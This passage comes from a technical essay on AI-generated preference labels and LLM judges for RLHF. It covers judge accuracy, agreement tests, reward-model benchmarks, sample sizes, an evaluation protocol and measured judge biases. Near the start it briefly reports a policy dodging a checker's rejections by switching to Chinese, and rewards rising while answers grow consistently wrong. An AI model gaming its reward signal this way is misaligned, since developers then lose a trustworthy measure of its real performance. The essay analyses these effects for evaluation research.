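Language can affect the labels on any task. The *HRLAIF* figures combine Chinese and English pairs, so a weakness in one language would not show. Language can also cause errors in programmatic checkers. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of 226,000 rejected answers to mathematics problems, of which 38.5% were correct. The most common causes of these wrongful rejections were differences in language, formatting or notation. In an experiment with a checker that rejected English answers, the policy avoided rejection by answering in Chinese. A labeller that reads one language less well than another could create a similar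 but weaker incentive to switch languages.

### When judging is easier than producing

Sharma and colleagues pointed out that comparing two answers can take a language model more work than writing one, but this depends on the problem. Finding the two prime factors of 8,633 takes some searching, while checking that 89 × 97 gives 8,633 takes one multiplication. Judging has only a small advantage on other problems, such as finding the flaw in a long proof, where a reader may need to understand the problem about as well as the writer did.

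The advantage also depends on which model wrote the answer. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which a judge without reference answers caught 68% of the wrong answers from weak models but only 17% of those from strong models, apparently because the strong models' mistakes were more plausible. The judge also rejected 49% of the correct answers to the hardest quarter of the problems, compared with 0.6% for the easiest quarter. A judge will therefore become less reliable as the policy improves during training, and it is least reliable on the hardest problems, where the policy has most to learn.

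In *HRLAIF*, giving GPT-3.5 a reference answer raised its accuracy as a judge from chance to about 80%, because it could compare two answers instead of solving the problem. Fetanat's code judge also had a reference, but it still approved programs that a syntax checker would have rejected without needing tests or a reference.

Without either aid, a developer can sample many answers from the policy and treat the most common one as correct. The rewards can be accurate even when this majority answer is usually wrong. In one study, only 37% of the majority answers were right at first, but 92% of the rewards were, because most wrong answers differed from the wrong majority answer and so correctly earned no reward. But the policy gradually learns to give the same answer across attempts, even when that answer is wrong. In a longer run, the accuracy of the rewards fell from about 80% to 48% within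 260 steps while the reward kept rising.

An occasional outside check can prevent much of this damage. In one experiment, adding correct labels for a well-chosen 20% of the problems prevented the collapse, but labelling the same number chosen at random did not. Another method, JURY-RL, tries to prove the majority answer in Lean, a programming language that checks proofs mechanically. One model trained this way averaged 35.4 over nine benchmarks, compared with 35.6 for training on the true answers. Lean checks only the formal statement, which a model must first translate from the question and answer. About 15% of the answers that passed this procedure were still wrong.

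## How to check that AI labels work on a new task

A labeller that does well on summaries may do no better than chance on mathematics, so a developer with a new task can't rely on published results for an old one. The cheapest check is to compare the labeller's choices with people's before training anything. The next is to test the reward model on human preferences, and the last is to have people compare the outputs of the finished policies. Only the last check directly measures which policy people prefer. The first two can expose a bad labeller for a few hundred dollars, but a good result on either is weaker evidence than it seems that people will prefer the finished policy.

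### How much agreement to expect

A labeller agreement of 75% could be excellent or poor, depending on how often people agree with each other. Suppose every pair has a right answer and two annotators agree on 75% of pairs. If they make mistakes independently and equally often, each is right with some probability $a$. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

$$a^2 + (1-a)^2 = 0.75$$

which gives $a \approx 0.854$. A perfect labeller would therefore match a single annotator only about 85% of the time, because the annotator is wrong on the rest. A labeller that is right with probability $q$ matches the annotator on a share $qa + (1-q)(1-a)$ of pairs. By this formula, 78% agreement would mean that the labeller is right about 90% of the time, which is more often than the annotators are.

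That flattering conclusion assumes that mistakes are independent. Suppose half of the pairs are so easy that everyone agrees, and the other half are so close that people choose at random. Two annotators would still agree 75% of the time, but no labeller could expect to agree with an annotator more often than that, so 78% would be luck. Collecting five labels per pair helps distinguish these cases. About 16% of pairs should split three to two if mistakes are independent, compared with about 31% if the pairs are a mix of easy and close ones.

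Shared mistakes inflate the agreement rate. If the annotators and the AI labeller both overrate long responses, for example, they will agree more often without being right more often. Agreement well above the calculated ceiling is therefore a reason to suspect shared mistakes.

Comparing the labeller with the majority of three annotators, instead of with one, makes good and mediocre labellers easier to tell apart. Under the first assumption the majority is right 94% of the time, so a perfect labeller would agree with it 94% of the time, compared with 85% for a single annotator. With 300 pairs, the margin of error is still about five points either way. The pairs should come from the policy about to be trained and include the doubtful ones, whereas Lee and colleagues tested their summary prompts on high-confidence pairs.

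### Testing whether a labeller can replace an annotator

*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) presents a formal test for comparing an AI labeller with people. The test checks whether the labeller represents a group of human annotators about as well as a member of the group does. It requires at least three annotators and 50 to 100 examples.

The test leaves out one annotator at a time. For each example, it compares two figures: how well the labeller's answer matches the remaining annotators' answers, and how well the omitted annotator's answer matches them. Let $\rho^f$ be the share of examples on which the labeller matches at least as well as the omitted annotator, and $\rho^h$ the share on which the annotator matches at least as well as the labeller. Ties count towards both. The labeller beats that annotator if the data show, at the usual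 5% significance level, that

$$\rho^f > \rho^h - \varepsilon$$

The allowance $\varepsilon$ reflects the labeller's lower cost. Calderon and colleagues set it at 0.1 for crowdworkers, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.2 for experts, who cost the most to hire. After a correction for running several tests at once, the labeller passes if it beats at least half of the annotators.

Suppose that, across 100 examples, the labeller matches the other annotators better than the omitted annotator does on 15, worse on 20, and equally well on 65. Then $\rho^f$ is 0.80 and $\rho^h$ is 0.85. With the allowance of 0.2 for experts, the labeller passes (p is below 0.01 before the correction), but with the allowance for crowdworkers the result is inconclusive (p is about 0.2). A pass at 0.2 therefore means that the labeller is less than 20 points worse than an expert on this measure, which may be acceptable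 but doesn't mean it is as good as an expert.

Calderon and colleagues tried six models from 2024, including GPT-4o, on ten datasets. At least one model passed on nine of them with some form of prompting. No model passed on MT-Bench, the dataset closest to preference labelling, in which experts compared two conversations with an assistant. MT-Bench had only 120 comparisons and about two experts per comparison, which weakens the result as evidence against AI labels. GPT-4o matched the majority verdict on that dataset 68% of the time, while the experts agreed with one another 66% of the time.

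On SummEval, where experts rated summaries from 1 to 5, no model passed without worked examples, but two passed after seeing four. In contrast, worked examples lowered agreement on summaries for Lee and colleagues' labeller. This may be because examples can show a labeller how generously people score on a five-point scale, whereas a labeller choosing between two summaries has no scale to learn.

The test requires the same few annotators to label all the examples, but preference data usually come from a large pool of people who each label a small share. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement. It repeatedly draws three human labels for each example and measures how well they agree, then replaces one with the model's label and measures again. The model passes if the replacement very probably increases disagreement by no more than a tenth.

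The measure here is Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. For evenly balanced choices between two responses, 60% raw agreement corresponds to an alpha of about 0.2. On MultiPref, a dataset of human preferences between model responses, alpha among the human labellers was 0.28, so a replacement was allowed to lower it by at most 0.072. Substituting labels from Gemini 3.1 Pro raised alpha to 0.33, and substituting labels from GPT-5.6 Terra lowered it to 0.24.

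Omar and colleagues tested 18 models on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. Models passed in 35% of the 201 combinations of model and dataset with a standard reasoning prompt, and in 47% when each model used its best prompt. Results depended more on the dataset than on the model. Every model passed on the sentiment of restaurant reviews, and none passed on judging persuasiveness. About 100 examples were usually enough. The strongest evidence that the test works comes from an image dataset with known answers. Eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as people passed, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did.

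Two warnings apply especially to preference labelling. When people barely agree, a model that answers at random can pass, so Omar and colleagues recommend the test only where alpha is at least 0.2. They also acknowledge that it can't detect mistakes that the model shares with the annotators. In addition, both tests ignore the direction of the errors, as labeller agreement does. In the worked example above, the labeller could have chosen the longer response in all 20 examples that it lost, and it would still pass at the expert allowance.

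### Why an accurate reward model may not train a better policy

After training a reward model on the AI labels, the developer can measure how often it gives the higher score to the response that people preferred. This shows whether the reward model has learned something useful from the labels. Lee and colleagues published these accuracies for all three of their tasks, but they are a poor guide to how well the policies performed.

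| Task | Reward model from human labels | Reward model from AI labels | Result for the trained policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 79.3% | 74.2% | No clear difference |
| Helpful dialogue | 76.0% | 67.8% | No clear difference |
| Harmless dialogue | 72.1% | 69.7% | AI labels gave more harmless responses |

The reward model scores alone would have been misleading. Reward models trained on human labels scored higher on every task, by as much as eight points, probably because the test was biased towards them. The held-out preferences came from the same annotators as the human training labels, so a reward model could score well partly by learning those annotators' habits. The new raters who compared the finished policies didn't necessarily share those habits.

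A second experiment, by Lee and colleagues, is harder to explain this way because both summarisation policies were trained on AI labels and differed only in the labelling prompt. Labels from a short prompt agreed with people 76.1% of the time, and labels from a detailed prompt with written reasoning agreed 78.0% of the time. The reward model trained on the short-prompt labels was more accurate, at 77.9% against 74.2%. Yet raters preferred the policy trained on the detailed-prompt labels by 59% to 41%, or 55% to 45% after correction for length.

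In this case labeller agreement correctly predicted which policy would win, while reward-model accuracy favoured the other one. The experiment covers only one pair of policies, and Lee and colleagues themselves ask for more rigorous work, so it is too little evidence to conclude that agreement is the more reliable check in general. A possible explanation for the result is that accuracy measures only which response scores higher, whereas reinforcement learning also depends on how much higher. Labels that follow written reasoning tend to be closer to 0 or 1, which trains the reward model to leave wider gaps between scores, but nobody has tested whether that happened here.

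Under the formula for the ideal policy, with β at 0.05, a score gap of 0.01 multiplies the odds of the better response over the worse one by only 1.2. A reward model could therefore rank every pair correctly and still hardly train the policy, if all its score gaps were that small. The developer could fix this by lowering β or rescaling the scores, but would first have to notice that the gaps were too small.

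A reward model's usefulness depends on both its accuracy and how much its scores vary across the policy's responses to the same prompt, according to the summary of *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin and colleagues, 2025) in *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025). The same reward model may clearly separate a weak policy's good and bad answers but give almost the same score to everything a stronger policy writes. A developer should therefore check the spread of scores on responses from the policy being trained, because a benchmark of other models' responses can't show this.

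### What reward-model benchmarks predict

Public benchmarks come with human or verified preferences already collected, but they may not reliably replace these checks. The first widely used one was RewardBench, with 2,985 prompts. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) introduced a larger benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations, with 18,593 prompts, and checked its results against actual training. Among the best reward models of the time, higher RewardBench scores were associated with *worse* policies after RLHF. This finding covers only top models, whose scores may differ too little to be meaningful, so it doesn't show that a poor reward model would work just as well.

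Malik and colleagues built RewardBench 2 to be harder than the original RewardBench and to predict later results better. It has 1,865 prompts in six areas, and most are previously unreleased questions from real users. In most areas, the reward model must pick the one good response out of four. The team then used reward models in two ways.

In the first, called best-of-N sampling, a policy writes several responses and the reward model picks one, without training the policy. Across 113 reward models, the benchmark score correlated at 0.87 with the quality of the responses picked from sets of 16, which is a strong result for filtering responses.

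The benchmark was much less informative for PPO training. The team trained an 8-billion-parameter policy from the Tülu 3 recipe with 17 reward models. The starting policy averaged 54.1 over nine tests of ability, and a version trained with DPO on the same preference data averaged 60.3. Very weak reward models gave worse policies, but every suitable reward model that scored between 49.8 and 68.5 on the benchmark gave about the same result as DPO.

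Some of the highest-scoring reward models produced clearly worse policies. The team had built all of these reward models from Llama 3.1 Instruct, whereas the policy came from Tülu 3. This mismatch mattered even though both descend from the same base model. Training the reward model on different prompts from those used in PPO also made the policy worse. Malik and colleagues advise developers to apply the training recipe of a high-scoring reward model to their own model instead of downloading that reward model.

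Best-of-N sampling and training probably give different results because sampling only selects from the starting policy's outputs, while training moves the policy toward whatever scores highest. The same gap appeared with Shum and colleagues' coding agents. You can use a benchmark to rule out a very poor reward model, but not to choose between two decent ones for training.

An average score also hides differences between tasks. Gemini 2.5 Pro, used as a judge in mid-2025, scored 89.8 on the benchmark's mathematics questions but 61.9 on following precise instructions, such as avoiding a particular letter. The reward model with the best overall average scored 12 points lower than Gemini on mathematics.

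### How many comparisons are enough

The finished policies need a blind comparison in which people see two responses to a new prompt and choose one. The number of comparisons depends on the smallest difference that the developer cares about. To tell a win rate $p$ from an even 50%, the number needed is approximately

$$n = \frac{\big(1.96 \times 0.5 + 0.84\sqrt{p(1-p)}\big)^2}{(p-0.5)^2}$$

The constant 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference (80% power).

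| True win rate | Independent comparisons needed |
|---|---|
| 60% | about 190 |
| 55% | about 780 |
| 53% | about 2,200 |
| 52% | about 4,900 |

Detecting a difference half as large takes roughly four times as many items. Few studies of AI feedback use close to the numbers in the lower rows of the table. Lee and colleagues used about 2,000 distinct items across all their experiments, with three raters for each item. Extra raters help less than extra items would, because people who read the same two responses tend to agree. If the correlation between their verdicts is 0.5, three ratings of one item give about as much information as one and a half independent ratings.

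Testing the two policies directly against each other also takes far fewer comparisons than testing each against the starting model. Suppose one policy beats the starting model 71% of the time and another beats it 74%. Detecting that gap would take about 3,500 comparisons for each policy, or 7,000 in all. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the second policy should win about 53.8% of direct comparisons with the first, and about 1,400 comparisons are enough to detect that.

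To show that AI labels are *as good as* human ones, a developer has to choose the lowest acceptable win rate beforehand, say 47%, and then check that the whole confidence interval lies above it. If the policies are equally good, this also takes about 2,200 comparisons for an 80% chance of success.

All of these figures apply to a single pair of policies. Training again with a different random seed gives a different policy, and in Lee and colleagues' side experiments this variation between seeds was larger than the gap between human and AI feedback. More comparisons of the same pair can't remove that uncertainty, so you may learn more about the labels from two or three training runs with 800 comparisons each than from one run with 2,200.

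### Who should judge, and on what

Because thousands of human judgments are expensive, many developers use a language model as the final judge. The labeller is the worst choice, because the win rate would then partly measure how well the policy had learned the labeller's preferences, as with GPT-4's verdicts on UltraLM. A model from the labeller's family is little better, since it is likely to share those preferences and to favour writing like its own.

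Using a judge from another company reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. *SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2025) studied a small open reward model trained partly on Anthropic's human-labelled dialogues. The model disagreed with the human label on 26% of the pairs. The researchers also had GPT-4 Turbo, which played no part in training the reward model, assess the same responses. GPT-4 Turbo agreed with the human labels on 86% of the pairs where the reward model had matched them both before and after training on the dialogues, and on 34% of the pairs where the reward model had contradicted them both times.

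Two separately trained models often disagreed with the human labels on the same pairs. The human labels may be wrong there, and Revel and colleagues attribute some of the disagreement to ambiguous data. The two models may also share a misunderstanding. People could settle the question by rereading those pairs, but a third model could not. For the same reason, a developer who uses a model as the final judge should have people repeat a few hundred of its comparisons. These should involve the trained policies, because a judge that was reliable on the starting policy's writing may be unreliable on theirs.

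The judge should be as unrelated as possible to the model that supplied the labels, whereas a reward model should have the same origin as the policy it trains. Choosing a checkpoint is part of judging, so the labeller shouldn't do that either.

The results also need splitting by type of task. Suppose 70% of the test prompts are conversation and 30% are mathematics. If the new assistant's win rate over the old version is 60% on conversation and 40% on mathematics, its overall win rate is 54%, which looks like a modest success and hides the loss on mathematics. Something similar happened in *HRLAIF*, where annotators preferred a policy that gave fewer satisfactory answers. For tasks with right answers, raters should therefore record correctness separately from preference.

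Splitting the results can also matter within a single task. When Calderon and colleagues separated the four qualities that experts rated in SummEval, most models passed for coherence and relevance but failed for fluency and consistency with the source. Omar and colleagues divided the annotators by demographic group. Four models could replace a typical annotator in judging the safety of conversations, but only one passed in all 13 groups, and the other three failed among Latinx annotators.

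When results are split by category, each category needs enough data of its own. With 20 prompts per category, as in *HRLAIF*, a 50% win rate would have a margin of error of about plus or minus 22 points. Choosing three or four categories in advance, especially those where the labeller seems weakest, is more realistic than reporting a dozen with too little data to interpret.

### A protocol

For a developer with a new task and a modest budget, the following order avoids paying for training before the labels have earned it.

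1. **Measure the people first.** Sample about 300 prompts across the chosen categories and have the starting policy write two responses to each. Three annotators should label every pair without seeing the labeller's choice. If alpha is below 0.2, rewrite the instructions or find better-qualified annotators before going further.
2. **Choose the labelling prompt on one half of the pairs and test it on the other.** Run a replacement test on the second half, then read the pairs on which the labeller and the majority disagree. If the labeller's choices there have something in common, such as length, a pass shouldn't count. For questions with right answers, check the choices against known answers as well.
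3. **Label the training pairs and fit a reward model that starts from the policy's own lineage.** Its accuracy on the human-labelled pairs should be clearly above chance in every category, but a few points either way are no reason to prefer one set of labels. Check that its scores differ noticeably among several responses to the same prompt. With direct scoring, apply the same check to the labeller's scores.
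4. **Train on a small scale, at least twice.** Compare the results with the starting policy. That can show that the AI labels help, but it can't show that they match human labels, which would take a second policy trained on human labels for the same pairs. Where that is too expensive, a smaller comparison on a few thousand pairs is still informative.
5. **Have people compare the policies on new prompts.** Fix the number of comparisons, the categories and the acceptable loss beforehand. Hide which policy wrote which response, randomise the order, and report the win rate with and without a correction for length.

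Lee and colleagues (2023) put the price of a human judgment at $0.67. At that price, the 900 labels in the first step would cost about $600, and a final comparison of 2,200 pairs would cost about $1,500. Labelling the 92,000 pairs in the Reddit summary data would have cost about $62,000 with people and $5,500 with a model. The checks would add about $2,100 to the cost of using a model, which would still save most of the difference.

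## Which biases labelling models have

Labeller agreement measures how often a labeller departs from people's choices, but not what its mistakes have in common. To find that out, researchers build pairs of responses that differ in one feature and are otherwise about equally good. An unbiased labeller would call these pairs ties, or split its choices evenly if it had to pick. The size of the bias is then

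$$b = P(\text{picks the response with the feature}) - P(\text{picks the other response})$$

A score of 0 means the labeller has no lean, and 1 means it always picks the response with the feature. Without ties, a score of 0.4 means it picks that response 70% of the time.

*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) measured several biases this way in five models: Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B. The tests ran between April and June 2025, and newer models have since replaced most of the five.

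### Position

Lee and colleagues measured position bias by showing the labeller each pair of summaries in both orders and counting how often it chose the same slot both times. PaLM 2 Large did so on 18% of pairs, PaLM 2 Small on 21% and PaLM 2 Extra-Small on 56%.

When PaLM 2 Large chose the same slot twice, it chose the first slot 94% of the time, while Small and Extra-Small chose the second 91% and 99% of the time. Random guessing would have split these repeated choices equally between the slots, so all three models had a position bias, and its direction changed with model size. The bias may be even stronger on close pairs, since this test used only pairs on which the human annotator had been confident.

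Soumik concludes that position bias is now negligible, based on a test in which models compared 50 pairs of identical responses and could choose a tie. No model's score exceeded 0.04, a net difference of two pairs. But the test is easy, because a model only has to detect that the two texts are the same.

Soumik's results on real pairs are less reassuring. The five models judged 400 pairs from MT-Bench in both orders, and Soumik recorded a tie whenever the two verdicts differed. Ties rose from 3–24% of pairs, depending on the model, to 13–33%. The extra ties, 8–17% of pairs, are cases where a model chose a response in one order but not in the other. In about two thirds of these cases, the model had chosen the first response. For Gemini 2.5 Pro it was 34 out of 42, whereas random inconsistency would produce an even split. Soumik also cites JudgeSense, a 2026 benchmark on which eight of nine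 models showed a pattern of always answering "A" in pairwise tasks.

A study of 20 models from 2024 and 2025 provides another estimate. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, had each model compare other models' responses of roughly equal quality, in both orders and with no option to call a tie. They reported how often the model picked one designated response both times. Since either response could be the designated one, doubling this rate gives the approximate share of pairs on which the model kept to its choice. The rest are pairs on which its choice depended on the order:

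| Model | Choice depended on order |
|---|---|
| LongCat-Flash-Chat | 13% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 16% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 16% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 46% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 84% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 99% |

These figures are higher than a developer should expect in practice, because position has the most influence when neither response is clearly better. Larger models did better within both the Llama and PaLM 2 families, but size doesn't reliably predict consistency across families. The 12-billion-parameter Gemma was far more consistent than the 70-billion-parameter Llama.

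### Length

Length bias is harder to isolate, because a longer response often does contain more useful information. Soumik used two kinds of pair. In 50 pairs, the longer response was a model's rewrite of the shorter one, which added elaboration but no new facts and was 2.8 times as long on average. In another 25, the shorter response was a thorough answer cut to about 40% of its length, so the longer one was better. A labeller that chooses by length alone would pick the longer response in both sets, while one that chooses by content would pick it only in the second.

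All five models passed the second test, choosing the complete answer at least 88% of the time. On the padded answers they differed:

| Labeller | Longer over shorter | Formatted over plain |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.72 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.68 |

Soumik describes Claude Sonnet 4 as preferring concise answers, but its true length score could easily be zero, because with only 50 pairs these scores have a margin of error of up to ±0.28. Llama and Gemini 2.5 Pro favoured longer answers by too much for it to be chance. Gemini 2.5 Pro also scored higher than the smaller and cheaper Flash, so these results give no sign that capability removes the bias.

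The score also depends on the prompt. When Soumik asked for step-by-step analysis before the verdict, GPT-4o's score rose from −0.04 to +0.26 and Claude's from −0.12 to +0.06. A developer should therefore measure length bias with the prompt that will produce the labels.

### Formatting

The last column of the table shows style bias, measured as a preference for Markdown, which adds headings, bullet points and bold type. Each of the 50 pairs presented the same content in Markdown and in plain prose, and the models judged every pair in both orders. Four of the five models strongly preferred the Markdown version. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score of 0.76 means it chose Markdown about 88% of the time, if it declared no ties.

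Soumik calls style the dominant bias, far larger than position bias. That ranking is less certain than the scores make it look, because the style score of 0.76 comes from responses that looked different and the position score of 0.04 comes from identical responses. Llama's length score was also slightly higher than its style score. Still, a style bias this large is a serious problem for a labeller, and greater capability doesn't seem to reduce it. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, among the strongest models tested, had two of the three highest style scores.

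The preference for formatting would be correct if formatting makes a response easier to read, and the results by subject partly support this. On mathematics questions Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude chose Markdown every time, but on creative writing their scores fell to 0.25 and 0, and GPT-4o leaned toward prose (−0.45). Headings and lists probably help more in a worked solution than in a story.

To test the objection, Soumik and a volunteer each judged the same 30 pairs, with the two responses in random order. They chose Markdown 57% of the time, compared with 53% for GPT-4o and between 73% and 97% for the other four models. The 57% is a rough figure because it comes from 60 verdicts, half of them by the study's author. Chance could explain the gap to 73% but not the gap to 97%.

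The two annotators agreed on 53% of the pairs, about what we would expect if their formatting preferences were unrelated. The models' preferences were much more uniform. If thousands of people labelled such pairs, many of their differences would cancel out, but thousands of labels from Gemini 2.5 Pro would nearly all favour the same format.

### Self-preference

Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) reported in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* that models acting as evaluators tended to choose their own output over other models' and could often tell which output was theirs. *Manipulating Self-Preference in LLMs*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reviews the early evidence. It reports that this self-preference appeared on summaries that people considered equally good, and that it was stronger in models that were better at recognising their own writing.

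A labeller may often pick its own response because that response is better. The LessWrong post calls self-preference "disproportionate" only when it exceeds what quality justifies, and measuring that excess requires an independent standard of quality. Where questions have known answers, one can count how often a labeller votes for its own response when that response is wrong. This count must be compared with how often it votes for other models' wrong responses, because otherwise a labeller that misjudges hard questions will seem to favour itself.

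Yang and colleagues designed a method for questions without known answers. Their 20 models each answered 100 everyday requests, such as how to clean a showerhead. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which wrote none of the answers, scored each one from 0 to 10 in steps of 0.25. The researchers averaged the two scores and treated answers within 0.25 points of each other as equal. Each model then compared its own answers with equally good ones by other models, in both orders. Self-preference is

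$$\beta = \rho_{\text{own}} - \rho_{\text{other}}$$

where $\rho_{\text{own}}$ is the share of pairs in which the model picked its own answer both times. The baseline, $\rho_{\text{other}}$, is how often it picked a designated answer both times when two other models had written the pair. The baseline is needed because a model that is easily swayed by order will rarely pick any answer twice, including its own.

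The table shows seven of the models. Its last column gives each model's accuracy on 100 pairs in which one answer was clearly better, by at least 2.5 points.

| Model | Picked own answer | Picked designated answer | Self-preference | Accuracy on clear pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongCat-Flash-Chat | 74% | 43% | +0.31 | 87% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 57% | 34% | +0.23 | 82% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 57% | 42% | +0.15 | 81% |
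| Grok 4 Fast | 37% | 34% | +0.04 | 85% |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | 40% | 37% | +0.02 | 82% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 12% | 27% | −0.15 | 84% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19% | 42% | −0.23 | 84% |

Of the 20 models, eight significantly favoured their own answers and nine significantly favoured other models' answers. Capability made no clear difference. LongCat-Flash-Chat was the most accurate model on the clear pairs and had the strongest self-preference. DeepSeek-V3.2 leaned toward its own answers much more than the older DeepSeek-V3-0324 did, though both were equally accurate. (Two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi K2 Thinking, did no better than chance on the clear pairs, perhaps because the prompt demanded a single letter as the answer. Their self-preference scores mean little.)

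The reliability of these bias scores depends on whether the paired answers really were equally good. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro differed by 0.54 points on average when they scored the same answer, twice the gap that Yang and colleagues allowed within a pair. Three human experts also sorted 1,000 answers into groups of equal quality, and their groups matched the automatic classification on 80% of pairs. That is respectable, since the researchers had chosen difficult pairs, but the remaining errors may not be random. If a weak model's answer gets the same score as a strong model's, the weak model's answer is more likely to have been scored too generously. A strong model that simply chose the better answer would then seem to favour itself, which could hide a real benefit of capability. This can't be the whole explanation, because Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote high-scoring answers and had the most negative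 bias score.

Subtracting the baseline can't fully remove general preferences for style and length, although Yang and colleagues say it removes them. A labeller that prefers bullet points and uses them in its own answers will often pick its own answer for that reason. In the baseline pairs, the designated answer is as likely to be the one without bullet points, so the preference averages out there and the subtraction leaves it in $\beta$. The score therefore combines any preference for the model's own text as such with a preference for features that its text happens to have. *Beyond the Surface* (2025), which used three other models' verdicts as its standard of quality, likewise found that response style affects measured self-preference.

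### Recognition, shared errors and names

The link between self-recognition and self-preference suggests that a labeller favours text because it identifies the text as its own. A reader's comment on Panickssery and colleagues' paper proposes a simpler explanation, that a model judges an answer by in effect answering the question again and comparing the results. Two attempts by the same model are more alike than attempts by different models, so a model will more often mark its own answers correct, even when they are wrong. A person grading an exam they had taken the week before would do the same.

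On that account, a labeller should also favour other models that make similar mistakes. The Decoder reports some evidence of this, from research that measured how similar models' errors are and found that models acting as judges tend to favour models whose errors resemble their own. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) describes a related bias, "preference leakage", in which a judge favours a model trained on text from the judge itself, from its ancestor or descendant, or from another model in the same family. A developer who uses one company's models to both write and label responses should therefore expect some of this bias, even if the two models are different versions. Yang and colleagues did not separate family preference from self-preference.

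Models can prefer one option over another because of a name alone. techtrenches.dev's *The Bias Lives in the Weights*, a newsletter article, describes a 2025 experiment in which GPT-4o and Gemini rated job candidates, security tools and medical chatbots. Each gave higher ratings to options connected with its own company. When the researchers told a model that it was a competitor's product, it favoured the competitor instead. *Do LLMs have opinions about other LLMs and do they act on* tests for the same kind of bias in code review by keeping the code fixed and changing only the name of the model said to have written it. Labelling prompts don't normally name the author of a response, so this bias is easy to avoid as long as the responses don't name their author either.

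### Political and social values

To test for bias towards particular values, researchers usually match two texts on everything except the value in question. TwinViews, a 2024 dataset described by techtrenches.dev, contains 13,855 pairs of political statements, one left-leaning and one right-leaning, on the same topic. Its creators gave the statements to reward models trained on truthfulness datasets, which are meant to teach a model to prefer true statements to false ones. The models scored the left-leaning statements higher, even after the researchers removed explicitly political and factually loaded pairs.

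This result is harder to interpret than a preference for Markdown, because two statements on the same topic may not be equally well supported, and a reward model for truthfulness should prefer the better-supported one. The TwinViews paper says only that the result raises questions about what models learn from such datasets, not that truthfulness itself causes the lean. The lean may not affect most preference labels, since two summaries of a Reddit post, for example, seldom differ in their politics. It matters more when the prompts ask about policy.

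Biases about people are easier to isolate, because a researcher can change a person's age, religion or gender and leave the rest of the description alone. Yaniv Dover and Valeria Lerman did this with more than 43,000 simulated decisions, including how much to lend a small business owner and whether to trust a babysitter. The press release *The Hidden Logic Behind AI's Judgments of People* (GlobeNewswire, 2026) reports that models often treated older people more favourably, that religion particularly affected decisions about money, and that gender affected decisions in some models and scenarios. Different models sometimes favoured different traits. The models' biases were more consistent, and sometimes stronger, than those of about 1,000 people given the same scenarios.

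The models in that study judged people, whereas a labeller judges responses. A labeller's bias about people could still affect its choice when the responses contain a judgment about a person, such as two drafts of advice on a loan application. A labeller with a bias about age could prefer the more generous draft for an older applicant and the stricter one for a younger applicant. Dover and Lerman did not test this.

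Measuring values also requires a standard. *EigenBench* has models judge one another's responses against a written list of values. It then averages their verdicts, giving more weight to models that score well themselves, on the assumption that a kinder model is a better judge of kindness. Averaging reduces biases peculiar to one model, but a bias shared by all the models would remain in the result.

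### Human annotators have biases too

Human labellers are biased too, so a labelling model's bias only counts against it if human labelling is better. People also favour longer responses, as the length corrections in the summarisation studies showed. Their backgrounds matter too. According to techtrenches.dev, the preference data behind InstructGPT, the OpenAI model that preceded ChatGPT, came from about 40 contractors. They lived mostly in the United States and Southeast Asia, and about three quarters were under 35.

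People may also side with those who resemble them. *Verdicts on Reddit's Popular AITA Forum Shaped by…* (Herd, 2026) describes a University of Maryland study of 126,000 comments on a forum where users ask whether they were in the wrong in a personal conflict. Commenters who shared the poster's age or gender were more likely to take the poster's side, although the effect of shared age was weaker among older commenters. The commenters were volunteers, and paid annotators with written instructions may behave differently.

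Individual biases can cancel out across a large group of annotators, but not when a single labeller labels the whole dataset. Suppose half of the annotators choose the formatted response 80% of the time and the other half choose it 20% of the time. Every annotator is biased, but their combined labels split evenly. A single labeller that chooses the formatted response 80% of the time will keep that bias however many pairs it labels. Biases that most people share, such as a preference for longer responses, don't cancel in either case, and annotators recruited from one country and age range will share more biases.

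## How a labeller's bias enters the trained model

How much a labeller's bias changes the trained policy depends largely on the strength of the KL penalty. If a labeller picks the Markdown version of an answer 62% of the time, training on its labels can barely change the policy or can make it use Markdown in almost every answer. The formula for the ideal policy, which reweights the reference policy by reward, predicts how large this change should be.

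### From the labels to the policy

Suppose the reward model reproduces the labeller's preferences exactly. Each response's score then has two parts:

$$r(x,y) = q(x,y) + c\,f(y)$$

Here $q(x,y)$ is the response's true quality, $f(y)$ is 1 if the response has the feature and 0 if it doesn't, and $c$ is the bonus that the labeller's bias adds. When two responses are equally good and only one has the feature, the labeller picks that one with probability $\sigma(c)$ under the Bradley–Terry model, which is 62% for a bonus of 0.5.

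Putting this reward into the formula for the ideal policy gives

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{q(x,y)/\beta}\,e^{c f(y)/\beta}$$

The last factor is $e^{c/\beta}$ for every response with the feature and 1 for every other response. The bias therefore makes the odds of the feature (the share of responses with it divided by the share without it) $e^{c/\beta}$ times what they would be with an unbiased labeller. If responses with and without the feature are equally good, an unbiased labeller would leave the odds unchanged from the reference policy.

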